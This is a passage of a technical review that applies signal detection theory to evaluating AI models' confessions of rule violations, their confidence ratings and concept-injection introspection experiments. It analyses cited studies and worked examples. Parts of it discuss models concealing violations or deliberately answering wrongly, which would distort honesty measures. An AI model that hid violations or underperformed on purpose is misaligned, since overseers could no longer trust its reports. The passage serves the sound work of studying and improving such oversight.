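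Later tests found that the correction works only partly. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed the Confidence Database, a large collection of psychology experiments, and found that the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each one-unit increase in d′. In his simulations it dropped towards zero as d′ approached zero, unless the ratings were almost free of noise. The M-ratio was also unstable. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing meta-d′ by d′, made the dependence on d′ worse.

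Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data. Type-2 AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest version of a task, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. Recoding the ratings to make people appear more confident overall raised the M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations. Bias towards one of the two answers had no clear effect, but that experiment had only ten participants. The M-ratio was also poorly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.42 between days even at 400 trials per day. It is still much better than type-2 AUROC for comparing models of different skill, but a small difference in M-ratio between two models may come from differences in accuracy or overall confidence.

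### Is a confession a type-1 or a type-2 judgment?

"Did you break the rule?" can be a type-1 question, where the thing to classify is the run, just as it could be a review. The run either contains a violation or doesn't, regardless of what the model reports. The imaginary models A and B were scored this way to give each a d′ and a c. "Was your answer right?" is a type-2 question because the thing to classify is the model's own earlier judgment, so an admission of error is a report of low confidence in that judgment.

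The difference matters because the accuracy of a type-2 confession depends on the model's skill at the original task. Suppose the ideal responder says "I got that wrong" whenever its confidence is low. With a d′ of 2, it admits 86% of its errors and wrongly disowns 41% of its right answers. With a d′ of 1, the figures are 78% and 55%. The less able model looks less reliable at confessing, even though it makes full use of its evidence. An evaluator needs to know how accurate the original answers were before attributing such a gap to dishonesty.

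Deliberate violations do not fit the type-2 model well. Meta-d′ assumes that the responder tried to answer correctly and failed because its evidence was noisy. Suppose a model deliberately gave wrong answers to 40% of easy two-choice questions, then admitted exactly those errors. Its d′ would be only 0.51, and its M-ratio would be very large because of the deliberate errors rather than unusual self-knowledge. The type-1 reading is therefore safer for lies, concealment and broken instructions.

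| What the evaluator asks | Cases needed | Answers needed | What can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you break the rule? | Guilty and innocent runs | Yes or no | d′ and c |
| Did you break the rule, and how sure are you? | Guilty and innocent runs | Yes or no, with a rating | d′, c, meta-d′ and M-ratio |
| Was your answer to this two-choice question right? | Right and wrong answers to both kinds of question | The original answer and a rating | Meta-d′ and M-ratio for the original answers |
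| Was your answer to this open question right? | Right and wrong answers | A rating | Type-2 AUROC, but not meta-d′ |

A yes/no confession to a violation cannot yield meta-d′ alone, because it is a type-1 decision with no measure of how certain the model is of it. A yes/no verdict on a two-choice answer, however, works as a two-level confidence rating. It gives one pair of type-2 rates, which is enough in theory to determine meta-d′ but not to test whether the assumed curves are right.

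When violations are rare, most of model A's confessions are false. If it gave higher certainty ratings to the true ones, an overseer could use the ratings to decide which confessions to check first.

### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, collected the kind of data that meta-d′ requires. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 single sentences and asked for one of two answers and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in one task, whether it came from speech or writing in another, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it in a third. Each model saw 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others.

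| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

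Every M-ratio was below 1, so the confidence ratings never reflected all the evidence behind the answers. DeepSeek's confidence was useful in the sentiment task (type-2 AUROC 0.80) but nearly worthless in the missing-"the" task (0.57). Its M-ratio was about the same in both, which suggests that its ratings were less informative in the second task mainly because it discriminated less well there. Across the nine combinations of model and task, type-2 AUROC closely tracked d′ (rank correlation 0.9).

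Mistral judging speech or writing has a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek judging sentiment (0.77 against 0.69) but a lower type-2 AUROC (0.67 against 0.80). Servajean and Servajean attribute this to Mistral's lower d′, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Unbiased ideal responders with the same meta-d′ values and a fine rating scale would have type-2 AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.83, a difference of 0.06 instead of 0.14. The models used the full rating scale only in the sentiment task, and in some other tasks Mistral used two of the five ratings almost exclusively. Using so few ratings also leaves few points on the ROC curve, which makes the usual calculation underestimate the area under it.

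Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models adjust their criterion to the stakes. They repeated the tasks without confidence ratings, using prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk. GPT-5 shifted away from the risky answer in every task. In the speech-or-writing task, its c was −1.21 when the first answer was risky, −0.13 when the prompt mentioned no risk and 1.00 when the second answer was risky. At a d′ of 2.3, moving c from −1.21 to 1.00 would reduce how often it wrongly gave the second answer from about 52% to 2%. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted in the same direction, but by less.

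Discrimination mostly stayed the same across risk prompts. Only four of 27 comparisons of d′ showed a clear difference, though two of these were large (37% and 41%, both for GPT-5 on the missing "the"). A confession prompt that stresses the harm of hiding a violation, or of a false alarm, could similarly move a model's criterion, so two confession rates are comparable only if the prompts described the same stakes.

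### Temperature is not a criterion

Cacioli treated sampling temperature as another possible way to move the criterion. A language model scores each possible next word, and the temperature determines how strongly the highest scores dominate when the model converts them to probabilities. Since the scores themselves stay the same, he compared raising the temperature to changing the rewards in a human experiment, which moves people's criterion without changing what they see. Before collecting 168,000 answers from three small models, he registered the prediction that the area under the ROC curve would stay constant to within 0.016 as the criterion moved.

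The area changed by at least four times that amount. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the area rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, with no training in between. The higher temperature changed the answers and also spread out their log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. The models made no yes/no decision in this experiment either, so the "criterion" describes where those log-probabilities lay, not a choice by the model.

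Log-probability is also an imperfect stand-in for a belief that an answer is right, because it partly measures how natural the wording is to the model. When Cacioli had the models score the correct answers from the question set, they were usually no more probable than the models' own wrong answers ($d_a$ of about 0). They were clearly more probable than randomly chosen wrong answers ($d_a$ between 1.7 and 3.4). The models therefore had information about the truth, but the fluency of their own wrong answers masked it in the first comparison.

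A system prompt telling the small models to be cautious did not shift the criterion alone either. It changed c by at most 0.11, lowered $d_a$ by 0.11 to 0.25, and led Llama 3 to refuse 10.6% of the questions. GPT-5's large, orderly shifts may therefore depend on a capability that the small models lack.

A later analysis of the same answers, with a fourth model added, found a weaker effect of temperature. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy fell, but the informativeness of the log-probabilities hardly changed except in Llama 3's base version. The z-ROC slopes also depended on the binning method. The base model's slope was 0.78 with 20 bins of equal width and 1.18 with eight bins containing equal numbers of answers. Evaluators should therefore estimate the slope for each model rather than assume that it equals 1 or lies below 1.

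### Open questions have no d' to divide by

The later analysis, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), covers 224,000 answers to trivia questions and real search queries. Cacioli first reported M-ratios for the models, then withdrew them because the questions were open-ended and did not offer a choice between two alternatives. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the answers provide no hit rate and false-alarm rate from which to calculate a type-1 d′.

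Suppose a model gives 600 right and 400 wrong answers, and its confidence is high for 450 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones. The only d′ available comes from treating "right" as the guilty case and "high confidence" as the yes answer, which gives rates of 75% and 25% and a d′ of 1.35. But meta-d′ has to be calculated from the same confidence ratings. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, therefore compares the ratings with themselves and is near 1 however good or bad they are. Any departure from 1 reflects the shape of the ROC curves. Consistent with this, the M-ratios from Cacioli's data ranked the models in almost the same order as their z-ROC slopes did, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

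His *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), which predates the withdrawal, cites the differences between subject areas that he had found with this method. It proposes using such an analysis to find a model's weakest area, then training the model in that area. An M-ratio that mainly measures the shape of the curves would be a poor guide to which area to choose.

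The same objection applies to a study of confidence scales. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers on scales of different lengths, and tested a seventh on some of the scales. On the usual 0–100 scale, the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, which it gave 42% of the time. Even on a scale from 0 to 73, more than 70% of each model's ratings were multiples of five. An evaluator who asks for a rating from 0 to 100 will therefore get far fewer usable points on the ROC curve than the scale allows.

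Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio than the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and that of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. However, they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers. They also count a rating as high if it lies above a fixed share of the scale. With a 90% cutoff, high ratings are 19 and 20 on the shorter scale and 91 to 100 on the longer one, so changing the scale also changes which responses count as confident. The shorter scale may be better, but type-2 AUROCs for both scales would be more convincing evidence than these ratios.

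Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure based on the information theory of confidence that Dayan (2023) developed in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. In the example, 600 right answers out of 1,000 give an entropy of 0.97 bits. Of the 550 high-confidence answers, 82% are right, compared with 33% of the other 450. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.79 bits, so confidence removes 0.18 bits, or 19% of the total. Small samples inflate this figure, so Cacioli subtracted the value he got after randomly shuffling the confidence scores.

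This measure works for open questions, but unlike the M-ratio, it does not correct for skill. For the ideal responder at the start of this section, it is 13% when d′ is 2 and 4% when d′ is 1, although the responder uses all its evidence in both cases. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the four models in the same order as type-2 AUROC. It is best read as a measure of how useful a model's confidence is to someone deciding which answers to accept, not of how well the model monitors itself.

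He tested that use by keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest log-probability. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3 and by 17 for Gemma 2, and the four models ranked in the same order by accuracy gain as by the information measure. Starting accuracy may explain part of this pattern, since the base Llama 3 started at 48% and had more room to improve than Gemma 2, which started at 63%. As a share of the largest possible gain, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 improved more than the base version.

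### When the scorer makes the difference

All these analyses assume that the evaluator knows which answers are right. Cacioli used a program that accepted an answer if it matched, or nearly matched, one on a list. In his first study, a human check of 1,200 judgments found that the program had rejected 30% of the correct answers. He argued that this would not change the order of the conditions, because the same questions would produce the same long-winded answers at every temperature.

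That argument did not hold for comparisons between models. The program often rejected correct answers that came inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In the July 2026 version, Cacioli also accepted responses that contained a listed answer anywhere in the text, and recalculated everything.

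| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Information on TriviaQA | Information on search queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43% → 56% | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.24 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 43% → 48% | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54% → 58% | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60% → 63% | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.11 → 0.11 |

Before the correction, Mistral appeared to have the most informative confidence on both sets of questions. Afterward, it ranked third on TriviaQA and last on the search queries. (Cacioli's text still describes Gemma as the least informative on both, but his table puts Mistral lower on the search queries.) The correction also removed his most striking result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That relationship had been perfect on TriviaQA but weakened to a rank correlation of −0.80, which means little with four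 models. On the search queries, the corrected correlation was zero.

One likely reason for Mistral's high score is that its log-probabilities partly predicted which answers the program would reject. The program tended to mark longer answers wrong, and Mistral's longer answers may have had different probabilities from its short ones. The new ranking isn't final either, because in a further check of seven models, 18% of the answers the improved program rejected were correct, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models.

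A scorer can agree well with a reference overall and still have this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in models' responses. With all conditions pooled, its F1 score was 0.92 (1 is perfect), using another language model as the reference. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% in one condition to 33% in another. It undercounted unsupported claims by 4 percentage points in one condition and overcounted them by 15 in another, so it could have created a 19-point difference between conditions that were really the same. These figures are rough because each condition had only 48 responses, and the reference model may also have made errors.

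Confession tests face the same risk when a program or another model decides whether a report counts as a confession. Suppose two models both confess to 90% of their violations and falsely confess in 5% of innocent runs, but the judge misses 10% of the first model's confessions and 40% of the second's, because the second places them inside long explanations. The measured hit rates are then 81% and 54%, and the false-confession rates are 4.5% and 3%. These rates give the first model a d′ of 2.57 and the second 1.98, although both have a true d′ of 2.93. Calculating d′ does not remove this error, because the calculation uses the judge's verdicts in place of the models' answers. People would need to label a sample of reports from each model and compare the judge's error rates between models to detect it.

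## Experiments that plant a known internal state

A transcript can show whether a model broke a rule, but it usually can't show whether a model that says it was thinking about bread really was. In *concept injection*, the experimenter creates the internal state, so the model's report can be checked against it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. The experimenter records the activations while the model handles a request about bread, then subtracts the average activations for other topics to get a vector that represents bread. Adding this vector to the activations in a later conversation, at a chosen layer and strength, makes the model more likely to talk about bread. The experimenter then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Trials with an injection are the guilty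 cases, and trials without one are the innocent cases.

### Injected thoughts in Claude models

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment on Anthropic's Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes responses in which the model only noticed its own odd output. In one such response, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, produced the word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

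At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Ten successes in 50 trials and no false alarms in 100 give a corrected d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.7. Opus 4.1 therefore appears to discriminate moderately well and to be very reluctant to say yes. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would lower d′ to about 1.0.

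Training has a large effect on both rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its d′ was roughly zero. After the training, false alarms disappeared and the model detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. When Macar and colleagues then removed the direction in its activations that drives refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They take this as a sign that the model has more introspective capacity than it normally shows.

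That may be right, but these rates don't show that discrimination improved. With the refusal direction removed, the model has a d′ of 1.81, and the original model would have had the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate had been 0.12%. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 2,500 clean trials. Removing the refusal direction may therefore have mainly moved the criterion.

### When the injection itself causes the yes

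Calculating d′ in this way assumes that guilty and innocent cases differ only in the evidence about the question asked. But an injected vector is a large disturbance, and it might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. This would raise the hit rate without raising the false alarm rate, which is measured only in trials without an injection. Suppose a model says yes in 1.9% of trials without an injection and 32% of trials with one. Its d′ is 1.6, even if the injection would increase its yes answers to an unrelated question, such as whether the Earth is flat, by just as much.

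The experimenter has to ask control questions during the injection, because the injection itself could make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Neither adding trials without an injection nor using AUROC would separate that bias from detection of the injected thought. During injection, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers no to, and found no increase in yes answers. In a later test that Macar and colleagues describe, Godet found the opposite in Mistral-22B, a smaller model. Injection raised the score for "yes" by about as much for a question about an injected thought as for a question about whether 1+1=3.

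The same confound could affect confessions without any injection. A long run full of failed attempts might make a model more willing to accept any criticism, whether or not the model broke a rule. An evaluator who compares such runs with short, clean ones would credit the model with discrimination it does not have. The evaluator could detect this by also asking about violations that did not happen in the same runs where the model did break a rule.

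### Why control questions need log-odds

Counting yes answers can hide a bias even when the experimenter asks the right control questions. The *log-odds* of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the log-odds of yes equal the difference between the scores, called logits, that it gives the two words. A general push that adds a fixed amount to the score for "yes" therefore shifts the log-odds of every question equally, but its effect on the probability depends on where the question started. A shift of 3.2 has these effects:

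| Probability of yes without injection | With injection | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 46 |
| 10% | 73% | 63 |
| 1.9% | 32% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 0.0006% | 0.015% | 0.014 |

A question such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" may start near the bottom of this table. A question about injected thoughts probably starts higher, particularly if the model has just been told that half of the trials contain one. An experimenter who saw 32% for the injected-thought question and 0.015% for the breathing question would conclude that the injection affects only the first, although the push was the same for both.

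Comparing the shifts in log-odds avoids this mistake. With $\ell$ for the log-odds of yes,

$$\text{specific effect} = \left[\ell_{\text{test}}^{\text{injected}} - \ell_{\text{test}}^{\text{clean}}\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{control}}^{\text{injected}} - \ell_{\text{control}}^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

If the injection only creates a general bias, the two brackets are equal and the specific effect is zero. The formula assumes that a general bias adds the same amount to every question. Experimenters can't confirm this with one control question, so they need several.

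Lindsey's control results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bias toward yes is hard to detect on questions that almost never get a yes. A push of 3.2 in log-odds would raise yes answers to the injection question from 1% to 20%, roughly what he observed. The same push would raise a rate of one in a million to only about 25 in a million, too few to notice by counting answers. His controls do exclude a push strong enough to overturn plain facts. In another test, he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, and it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection. Injection raised this to 42%, a shift of about 1.1 in log-odds, but only 2 of the 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept. A control question that also starts near 20% would help show how much of that increase was bias.

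### The same shift on every question

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it a short sentence, injected a concept only while it processed that sentence, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They ran 4,000 trials, covering every combination of 10 concepts, 10 sentences, 8 layers and 5 strengths.

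Injecting at the first layer with the highest strength gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3%. But Hahami and colleagues adjusted this figure for the model's usual preference for "no" by counting a trial as correct if the injection raised the log-odds of "yes" at all. Every trial scored this way contained an injection, so a general push towards "yes" would also score close to 100%. Even with the injection, the model would not usually have said "yes". Its log-odds rose by an average of 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 32%.

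They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer is no. The log-odds of yes rose by 3.22, slightly more than for the question about an injected thought. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the specific effect averaged −0.01, with a spread of 0.03, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Injection into later layers slightly lowered the log-odds of yes, again by the same amount for both kinds of question. The shifts toward yes therefore gave no evidence that the model detected the injections. Such a close match between such different questions is surprising, since control questions shift by very different amounts in the larger models discussed below, and the test is worth repeating with other controls.

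### Two readings of r = 0.999

Three of the five authors returned to this result in a later paper on training models to introspect, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026). In the main text, they treat the correlation as proof that bias confounds the yes/no question in small models, but in an appendix they write that it confirms "genuine sensitivity to the injected activation pattern" rather than a bias towards yes.

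The correlation alone supports neither conclusion. If answers to the question about injected thoughts always shifted twice as far as answers to the control question, the correlation would be perfect, but half of the shift would be specific to injected thoughts. Both conclusions depend on the size of the difference between the two shifts. According to the main text, the shift for injected thoughts minus the shift for the control averages −0.006, with a spread of 0.033, so bias accounts for the whole effect.

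The appendix presents the same two numbers as the control question's own signal. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the control question moved by up to 3.22. It would have been good evidence of detection if the control question had stayed still while the other question moved a long way. If the control question had stayed within a few hundredths of zero, a correlation of 0.999 would mean that large shifts on the other question almost exactly followed tiny fluctuations on the control.

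The appendix also defines the signal as the log-odds of yes, not the change in those log-odds. The control question there was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", so an average near zero would mean that the model was about equally likely to answer yes or no during injection, which would be a severe bias towards yes.

The reported numbers are not evidence of detection under any of these interpretations. The appendix and the main text give the same numbers to three decimal places but attribute them to different sets of layers and strengths, so a drafting error seems the most likely explanation. Only the main text's conclusion follows from the data.

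### Forced choice in practice

Both papers use forced choice, where a bias towards answering yes cannot raise the score. In the first, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and had the model complete a statement saying which. They injected the concept into each sentence in turn, so a preference for one position could not raise the score either. With injection at the third layer (layer 2, counting from 0), the model chose correctly 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. Under the usual equal-variance assumptions, this corresponds to a d′ of between 2.8 and 2.9. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model lost both abilities when they injected the concept at the middle or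 later layers.

The same model had information about the injection that its yes/no answers did not convey. The comparison is not exact, because the yes/no test skipped the layers where forced choice worked best, but it shows how a model can have a d′ of zero in one kind of report and discriminate well in another.

Forced choice removes a bias towards yes but not every bias that an injection can cause. Hahami and colleagues found that immediately after the injection, all 32 attention heads in the next layer, which control how much the model draws on each part of the earlier text, shifted towards the injected sentence. This shift might make the model more likely to pick that sentence whatever the question. Asking an unrelated question during the same injections, such as which of the ten sentences is the most interesting, would test this. An injection into the first few layers is also close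 to changing the words that the model reads, so success there may be more like noticing an odd sentence than observing a thought.

Results from the best setting can also overstate typical performance. In the fine-tuning paper, Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B located the injected sentence 100% of the time at its best combination of layer and strength, but only 16.8% on average across the combinations tested, against 10% by chance. Training on this task raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the benefit carried over to comparing strengths, where the best version's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. This rise, from well below chance to roughly chance, is weak evidence that the model had learned to compare strengths, because each pair appeared in both orders and a model that ignored the injections would have scored about 50%.

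### Control questions in larger models

A uniform push towards yes explains less in larger models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what it had stored from the earlier text. With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of yes from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

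The experiment also included 34 control questions. Answers to those with a clear yes or no answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, while answers to those without one, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8.0 points. Answers to four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts. With some of the other documents, answers to these four shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts.

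Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude from the first group that the injection does not create a general bias towards yes, but the percentage-point changes do not establish this. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. The same shift would raise a factual question by less than 0.2 points if it started below about 0.0025%. Questions whose answer is clearly yes are also uninformative, because they have no room to rise. The questions about common misconceptions are more informative, but their 25.8-point rise could be a shift of 1.1 if they started near 37%, or of 3.6 if they started at 1%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also plot the shifts in logits, which are a better basis for the comparison.

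Another of their results is stronger evidence against a uniform push towards yes. When a poetic text about attention and memory replaced the explanatory document, the model answered yes 47% of the time without an injection. A uniform push would have visibly raised that rate, but injection lowered it. The prompt can also move the criterion much further than the injection does. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped the Qwen model raised false alarms to 97%, and balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

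### Controls that resemble the real question

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 clean trials and Llama gave none in 50, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

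Under injection, both models still answered most plain factual questions correctly. Lederman and Mahowald also estimated the odds of yes at intermediate layers by converting the activations there into word probabilities. Injection usually lowered these odds or left them unchanged on the factual questions. On the question about injected thoughts, it often multiplied them by 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to answer no. The problem requires comparing odds, and this comparison is evidence against a push toward yes that affects all questions equally.

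A bias could still be specific to prompts of this kind, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions that closely resembled the original. In one, Qwen read a conversation between a researcher and another model and had to judge whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model. Qwen had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. They therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. Even at one of these layers, with a particular injection strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

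These rates stayed below those for real injections, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of some genuine introspection. They suggest that the model is more likely to affirm an unusual claim when it is plausible. But the ranking would be the same if the injection raised the log-odds of a yes equally for every question, because less plausible claims start from lower odds. The rates of 16.3% and 53.9% differ by only about 1.8 in log-odds, and the questions could easily have differed by that much before the injection. Zero yes answers in a few dozen clean trials cannot rule out such a difference.

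Even the length of a control prompt affects how often a model reports a state. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between how often the model reported states in itself and in another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model *itself* lowered the rate just as much as asking about another model did. With a short prompt about another model, reports were considerably more frequent, though often still less frequent than the model's reports about itself.

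### What a correct yes shows

Naming the right concept does not prove that a yes was genuine. A general bias toward yes would not produce the right name, but injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. When Qwen3 235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it reported injections almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially for injections into the later layers. They conclude that the model can tell that something is unusual without knowing what.

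Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a harder test. After removing the vector, they asked the model to choose from a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts, so that a tendency to say a particular word would not produce the right number. At a late layer, the choices carried up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept perfectly. A bias towards yes cannot explain this result. But as Lederman and Mahowald point out, it shows that traces of the injection persist and influence the choice, not that the model recognises them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

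The mechanism in Gemma 3 27B is more complicated than a single direction that means yes. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and tested both adding and subtracting the difference between their vectors. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which could not happen if the reports depended on a single direction. They traced this to components that normally promote a "no" and that many different disturbances can switch off. Many of these components are also active in ordinary negative answers, so switching them off might make the model less likely to say no to other questions as well. Control questions during injection are therefore still necessary.

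The model may also be detecting something broader than an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the activations alone but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials, though they rarely gave false alarms on ordinary clean trials. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to distinguish altered prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original results may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes the activations, so the models may notice a real internal change and misjudge only its source.

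Under either explanation, a low false-alarm rate on ordinary innocent cases may not carry over to strange ones. A test of confessions therefore needs innocent runs as unusual as the guilty ones, such as runs in which the model followed every rule despite odd instructions or failed tools.

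## Training models to confess: comparisons before and after

Developers can make a model confess more often by rewarding confessions in *reinforcement learning*, in which a scorer rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The model might learn to make better use of its evidence about whether it broke a rule, which would raise d′. It might also learn to confess on weaker evidence, and signal detection theory predicts how much weaker.

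### How a reward moves the criterion

Suppose a missed violation costs the model $C_M$ in reward, a false confession costs $C_F$, and correct reports cost nothing. When the evidence has strength $x$, confessing is the better choice if

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid x)\,C_M > P(\text{innocent} \mid x)\,C_F$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is the odds of guilt before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (how many times as likely such evidence is in a guilty case as in an innocent one). With $b$ for the share of training cases that contain a violation, the model should therefore confess whenever

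$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{guilty})}{p(x \mid \text{innocent})} > \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{C_F}{C_M} = \beta$$

The threshold β is the odds of innocence times the relative cost of a false confession. For two normal curves of equal width, centred at 0 and d′, the likelihood ratio is $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. It equals β at $x = d'/2 + \ln(\beta)/d'$. Since c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint $d'/2$,

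$$c = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

With the d′ of 2.12 from the earlier worked example and violations in half of the training cases, c is zero if training penalizes both errors equally. The model then confesses to 86% of its violations and in 14% of innocent cases. If training penalizes a false confession only a fifth as much as a miss, c falls to about −0.76, and the model confesses to 97% of its violations but also in 38% of innocent cases.

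The same reward moves the criterion further in a model that discriminates less well, because the formula divides by d′. With even odds and a false confession at a fifth of the cost of a miss, the best rule gives:

| d′ | c | Hit rate | False-confession rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.61 | 98% | 87% |
| 2.12 | −0.76 | 97% | 38% |
| 3 | −0.54 | 98% | 17% |

The mix of training cases matters as much as the penalties for the two errors. With equal penalties and violations in 90% of the cases, c is −1.04 and the model falsely confesses in 49% of innocent cases. With violations in 10% of the cases, c is +1.04, and the model confesses to only 51% of its violations and in 2% of innocent cases. A training set made up mostly of violations can therefore produce false confessions even when the penalties are equal.

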